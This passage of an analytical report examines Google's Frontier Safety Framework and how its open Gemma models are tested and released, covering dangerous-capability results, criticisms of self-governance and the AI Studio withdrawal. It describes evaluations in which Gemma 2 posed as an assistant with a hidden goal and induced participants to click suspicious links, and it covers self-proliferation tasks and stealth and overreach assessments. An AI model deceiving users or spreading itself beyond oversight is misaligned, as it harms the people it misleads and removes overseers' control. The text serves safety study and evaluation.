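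Without the rival model, Google would have great difficulty making a safety case, because it would be giving everyone a new ability to cause severe harm, protected only by refusals that people can remove. The first company to publish therefore has to provide nearly all the justification, and later ones can point to its release. Google limits this somewhat by specifying a "non-Google" model in its example of a comparison, so it could not easily cite an earlier Gemma to justify the next one. Two companies could still justify new releases by citing each other's in turn.

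### How close Gemini has come

ConductAtlas reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's closed models, crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL itself, and that Google kept its safeguards active.

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google withheld the model from the public at first. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that selected cyber defenders received it early, without the usual guardrails. Google also applies safeguards below the cyber CCL, so the restricted launch does not prove that Argon had reached that level. Because Google held the weights, it could give defenders early access and then decide when to give access to everyone else, which it could not have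 done with an open model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This suggests that Argon had reached neither of the two CCLs on AI research.

The same report covers the risk that people lose control of the model. Google assessed Argon against both types of threshold in this area and also looked for cheating and overreach. Such assessments matter for the TCL on stealth because Google can accept the risk if a model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies.

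Argon was briefly Google's strongest model. On 28 October Google announced a stronger one, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity. Under Hassabis's one-year rule of thumb, a company could open a model of similar ability in late October 2027. If such a model had reached the cyber CCL, Google would face a decision much like the hypothetical one.

### Criticisms and Google's replies

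The most common complaint is that Google judges itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomed the TCLs and the higher security level but objected that the Framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Under the open-release clause, for example, Google alone would weigh the benefits and risks. The Framework says that some of the analysis has to be subjective because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. That is a fair reason to rely on judgement, but it does not explain why Google should be the only judge, since outside experts could make the same subjective assessments.

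Google involves outsiders in testing, and its report on Argon has sections on independent external tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But external testers can only supply evidence, and Google decides whether to release the model. Google also "aims" to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses a serious risk to public safety that safeguards have not dealt with, but it does not promise to do so.

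The same reviewer called the new section on governance thin. In its one paragraph, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had named three councils that might approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function", so outsiders now know less about who would approve the release of a dangerous open model than they did in early 2025.

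Google also ties some of its commitments to what the rest of the industry does. It writes that its security recommendations will be effective only if "the entire frontier AI field applies them", and that the field as a whole must adopt SL4 for models that automate AI research. The problem is real, because if one company pays for strong security and a competitor with an equally capable model does not, a thief will go to the competitor.

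The argument is weaker when Google is ahead. If only Google has a model that can automate AI research, nobody can steal an equivalent from a less careful company, so Google's own security determines whether the ability spreads.

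## How Gemma models are tested before release

Most Gemma models probably fall outside the Framework's full assessment, so the public evidence about their safety comes mainly from Google's technical reports and model cards. Google does content-safety work to keep the models from producing material such as hate speech. It has also tested for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, that could contribute to severe harm. It published the most about these capabilities in 2024, for Gemma 2, and has published much less about the stronger models released since.

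| Generation | Published results on content safety | Published results on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | Benchmark scores and human ratings | None |
| Gemma 2 | Benchmark scores and human ratings; policy violations in words only | Figures for hacking, finding software flaws, self-proliferation and persuasion; weapons knowledge in words only |
| Gemma 3 | Words only | Weapons knowledge, in words only |
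| Gemma 4 | Words only | None |

### Data filtering and refusal training

Google begins by filtering the training data. For the first Gemma, Google DeepMind used rules of thumb and AI classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text, and it filtered out some personal information. In Gemma 4's model card, Google DeepMind adds that it screened for child sexual abuse material at several stages. The effects of filtering can last longer than those of refusal training, because nobody can extract knowledge that a model never learned. But Google doesn't mention removing technical knowledge about weapons in either description.

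This first stage produces a pre-trained model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Google then trains it on example conversations. People also compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and Gemma learns to give answers that this model scores highly. Google uses this "instruction tuning" to teach refusals as well as helpfulness. It also publishes the pre-trained version, partly to encourage safety research.

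For the first generation, Google DeepMind tested about 400 prompts on basic safety, and raters preferred an updated Gemma 7B to a similar model from the French company Mistral 63.5% of the time, with ties split evenly. For Gemma 2 and 3, Google automatically generated large numbers of hostile prompts and had people label the answers that broke its policies. It called the violation rates low but gave no figures. For Gemma 4, El Abd and colleagues report "minimal policy violations" and major improvements in every category, again without figures.

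These results are useful to a company that wants to put Gemma in a customer-service app, but they provide little information about what a determined abuser could do with it.

### What Gemma 2 could do

*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the 27B model for several dangerous capabilities, alongside Gemini's scores. In the hacking tests, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The self-proliferation tests measured whether it could set up AI agents on other machines and acquire the resources to keep them running. One task was to install an open language model on a cloud server.

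| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking challenges (InterCode-CTF) | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Challenges based on the practice site Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed from start to finish | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Separate steps completed within those tasks | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

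CodeGemma 7B, an earlier programming model, solved 12 of the easier hacking challenges, and Gemma 2 solved nearly three times as many. Gemma 2 scored close to chance on most tests of spotting flaws in code. It failed the easiest self-proliferation task, installing a Bitcoin wallet, though it completed about half of the separate steps.

The researchers also estimated how much information an expert would have to supply for the model to finish every self-proliferation task. Gemma 2 needed 12,462 bits, about 13% more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. This estimate is more informative than a list of failed tasks because it gives some idea of how far the model is from succeeding.

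Gemma 2 outperformed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced less than seven months earlier, on two of the measures in the table, though it still trailed on Google's harder challenges. That lag is shorter than the year Hassabis suggested that August, but it mattered little at the time because both models were poor at hacking.

The persuasion studies used paid volunteers. After role-playing a chat between old friends with Gemma 2, 80% of them said they felt a personal connection with it. In another study, the model posed as a learning assistant with a hidden goal. It got 34% of participants to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obscure code, although Riviere and colleagues think people probably trusted it more because they were in a study. Gemma 2 did not raise significantly more money for charity than a plain request did. Human persuaders who argued for a false answer to a factual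 question moved people's beliefs towards it by 23% on average, while Gemma 2 had no measurable effect.

### Why Google tested Gemma 3 less

Google ran fewer tests on Gemma 3, though the model was stronger. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones", so Google reserved detailed tests for models that might pose a heightened risk.

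Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was such a case, because Gemma 3 had improved in science and mathematics. A model that reasons better about chemistry in general may also reason better about chemical weapons. The 27B model scored 89% on a set of mathematics problems, up from 55.6% for the largest Gemma 2. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 42.4%, compared with 34.3% for the older model.

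Google used multiple-choice questions, as it had for Gemma 2. It used its own set for biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and one by outside researchers for chemical hazards. Both times it concluded that the models' knowledge was "low", without giving a score. A low score would be fairly reassuring, since a model that can't pick the right answer is unlikely to guide someone through making a weapon. But readers can't judge how low it was without the score itself and the score expected from random guessing.

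The rule about stronger models is sensible as long as the stronger model is itself harmless. If Gemini can't do something dangerous, a smaller model built from the same technology probably can't either. There are small exceptions, such as Gemma 2 beating Gemini 1.5 Pro by 72% to 67% on one test of code flaws. The larger problem is that the rule becomes less reassuring as Gemini improves. Once Gemini has a dangerous ability, testing Gemini no longer shows that Gemma lacks it, even if Google's filters and account checks make Gemini itself safe to offer.

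### What Google has disclosed about Gemma 4

The improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was much larger than the one that had prompted the weapons test. El Abd and colleagues report that the largest model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.4% to 84.3%. Its competitive programming rating rose from 110 to 2,150, and its score on a hard set of command-line tasks rose from 4% to 36%. Part of the gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, but users get that mode too.

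Google's reasoning for Gemma 3 implies that this improvement called for at least another weapons test. Google may well have run one. El Abd and colleagues write that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini and that Google upheld its commitments under the Framework. But they describe results only for content policies and don't give even a verbal summary of any results for weapons, hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

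### Google's reasons for release

Google justified releasing the first three generations of Gemma mainly by their marginal risk. It expected each release to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because stronger models were already available. In the first report, Google DeepMind compared Gemma with larger "systems", which could include closed ones. For Gemma 2 and 3, Google compared them with larger open models. This is a better comparison because developers can't withdraw open models, including Gemma, after release.

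Google also acknowledged each time that it could not undo the release. In 2024, Google DeepMind gave this as its reason for emphasizing safety and said it might use staggered releases or other forms of access as capabilities advanced. Riviere and colleagues accepted that an irreversible release carries "inherent risk" but were confident that Gemma 2 would do more good than harm. For Gemma 3, Google wrote that irreversibility requires "rigorous risk assessment" in the same paragraph that explained its shorter list of tests.

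El Abd and colleagues don't mention irreversibility or a negligible effect. They say Google shares models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, but they don't explain how Google reached that view of Gemma 4. They could again have argued that the marginal risk was small, since at least six other open models stood above Gemma 4 31B on Arena in their own ranking from June 2026. However, all of those models had at least 744 billion weights and needed far more hardware.

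For both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google added that it had received no reports of malicious use. This is weak evidence, since Google can't see what people do with private copies.

### Testing a model that others can retrain

Users can remove the safeguards on an open model, so a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if it also reflects what the model could do once modified. Evaluators therefore need to distinguish what a model can't do from what it has been trained to refuse. Google tested Gemma 4 "without safety filters", but the refusals it had trained into the model presumably remained. That is right for a test of how the model behaves as published, but in a test of dangerous knowledge, evaluators could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

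Retraining can also make a model more capable. Scientists turned Gemma into C2S-Scale, a useful tool for cell biology, and a general test of the original model would not have predicted how well it worked. Someone with harmful aims and specialised data could improve a model at a narrow task in the same way. Google DeepMind admitted in its first Gemma report that it could not prevent people from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes.

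Evaluators can't try every modification, but they could adapt a private copy to the task they are worried about, using about the resources a serious abuser would have, and test it. The result would still be an estimate, because modification methods improve after release. Google says it tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and 3, but it doesn't report dangerous-capability results for modified copies. This probably didn't matter much for Gemma 2, which failed the harder tasks so thoroughly that a moderate improvement would not have made it a serious threat. Outsiders don't know how much improvement it would take to make Gemma 4 one.

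### The withdrawal from AI Studio

A dispute in 2025 showed how little Google can do about a flaw it learns of after release. At a US Senate hearing on 29 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations about a conservative activist. A Google vice-president replied that such "hallucinations", or confident false statements, were a known problem. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Gemma had also produced a false allegation of sexual misconduct about her, with links to news articles that did not exist. She told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

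According to VentureBeat, Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, "to prevent confusion". Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer general factual questions, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*.

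The weights almost certainly stayed downloadable. In a press release on 21 November, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the senator's office quoted her as writing that Google acknowledged Gemma "remains fully accessible to developers". She objected that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications, so removing Gemma from AI Studio did not contain it. She was right, because Google could not correct the copies by closing one website. By April 2026, Google was offering Gemma in AI Studio again, as the new Gemma 4 models.

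Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini did not invent allegations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented the fault. Her argument is only partly convincing, because small models store fewer facts. Google reported that Gemma 3 27B scored 10% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 44.3%. A less capable model is therefore less dangerous in some ways but more likely to make false claims about people. In 2024, Google DeepMind had named hallucination as a risk of open models.

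### How this compares with Gemini

Google publishes much more about its strongest Gemini models than about Gemma. It has released nothing for Gemma 4 comparable to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

Gemma's lower capability justifies some of this difference. Gemma 4 was very probably below the cyber CCL, so Google might have learned little from a full set of new tests. But lower capability doesn't explain why Google withholds the results of tests it has already run. If Gemma 4 went through the same evaluations as Gemini, Google could publish summary scores with almost no effort. It might want to keep the weapons questions secret, but it could still publish the scores, as it did for hacking in 2024.

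Google can't recall an open model, so it has reason to publish more about an open model than about an equally capable closed one. Outside review would be most useful before the weights are released, but Google published its Gemma 4 technical report about three months after releasing the first Gemma 4 models.
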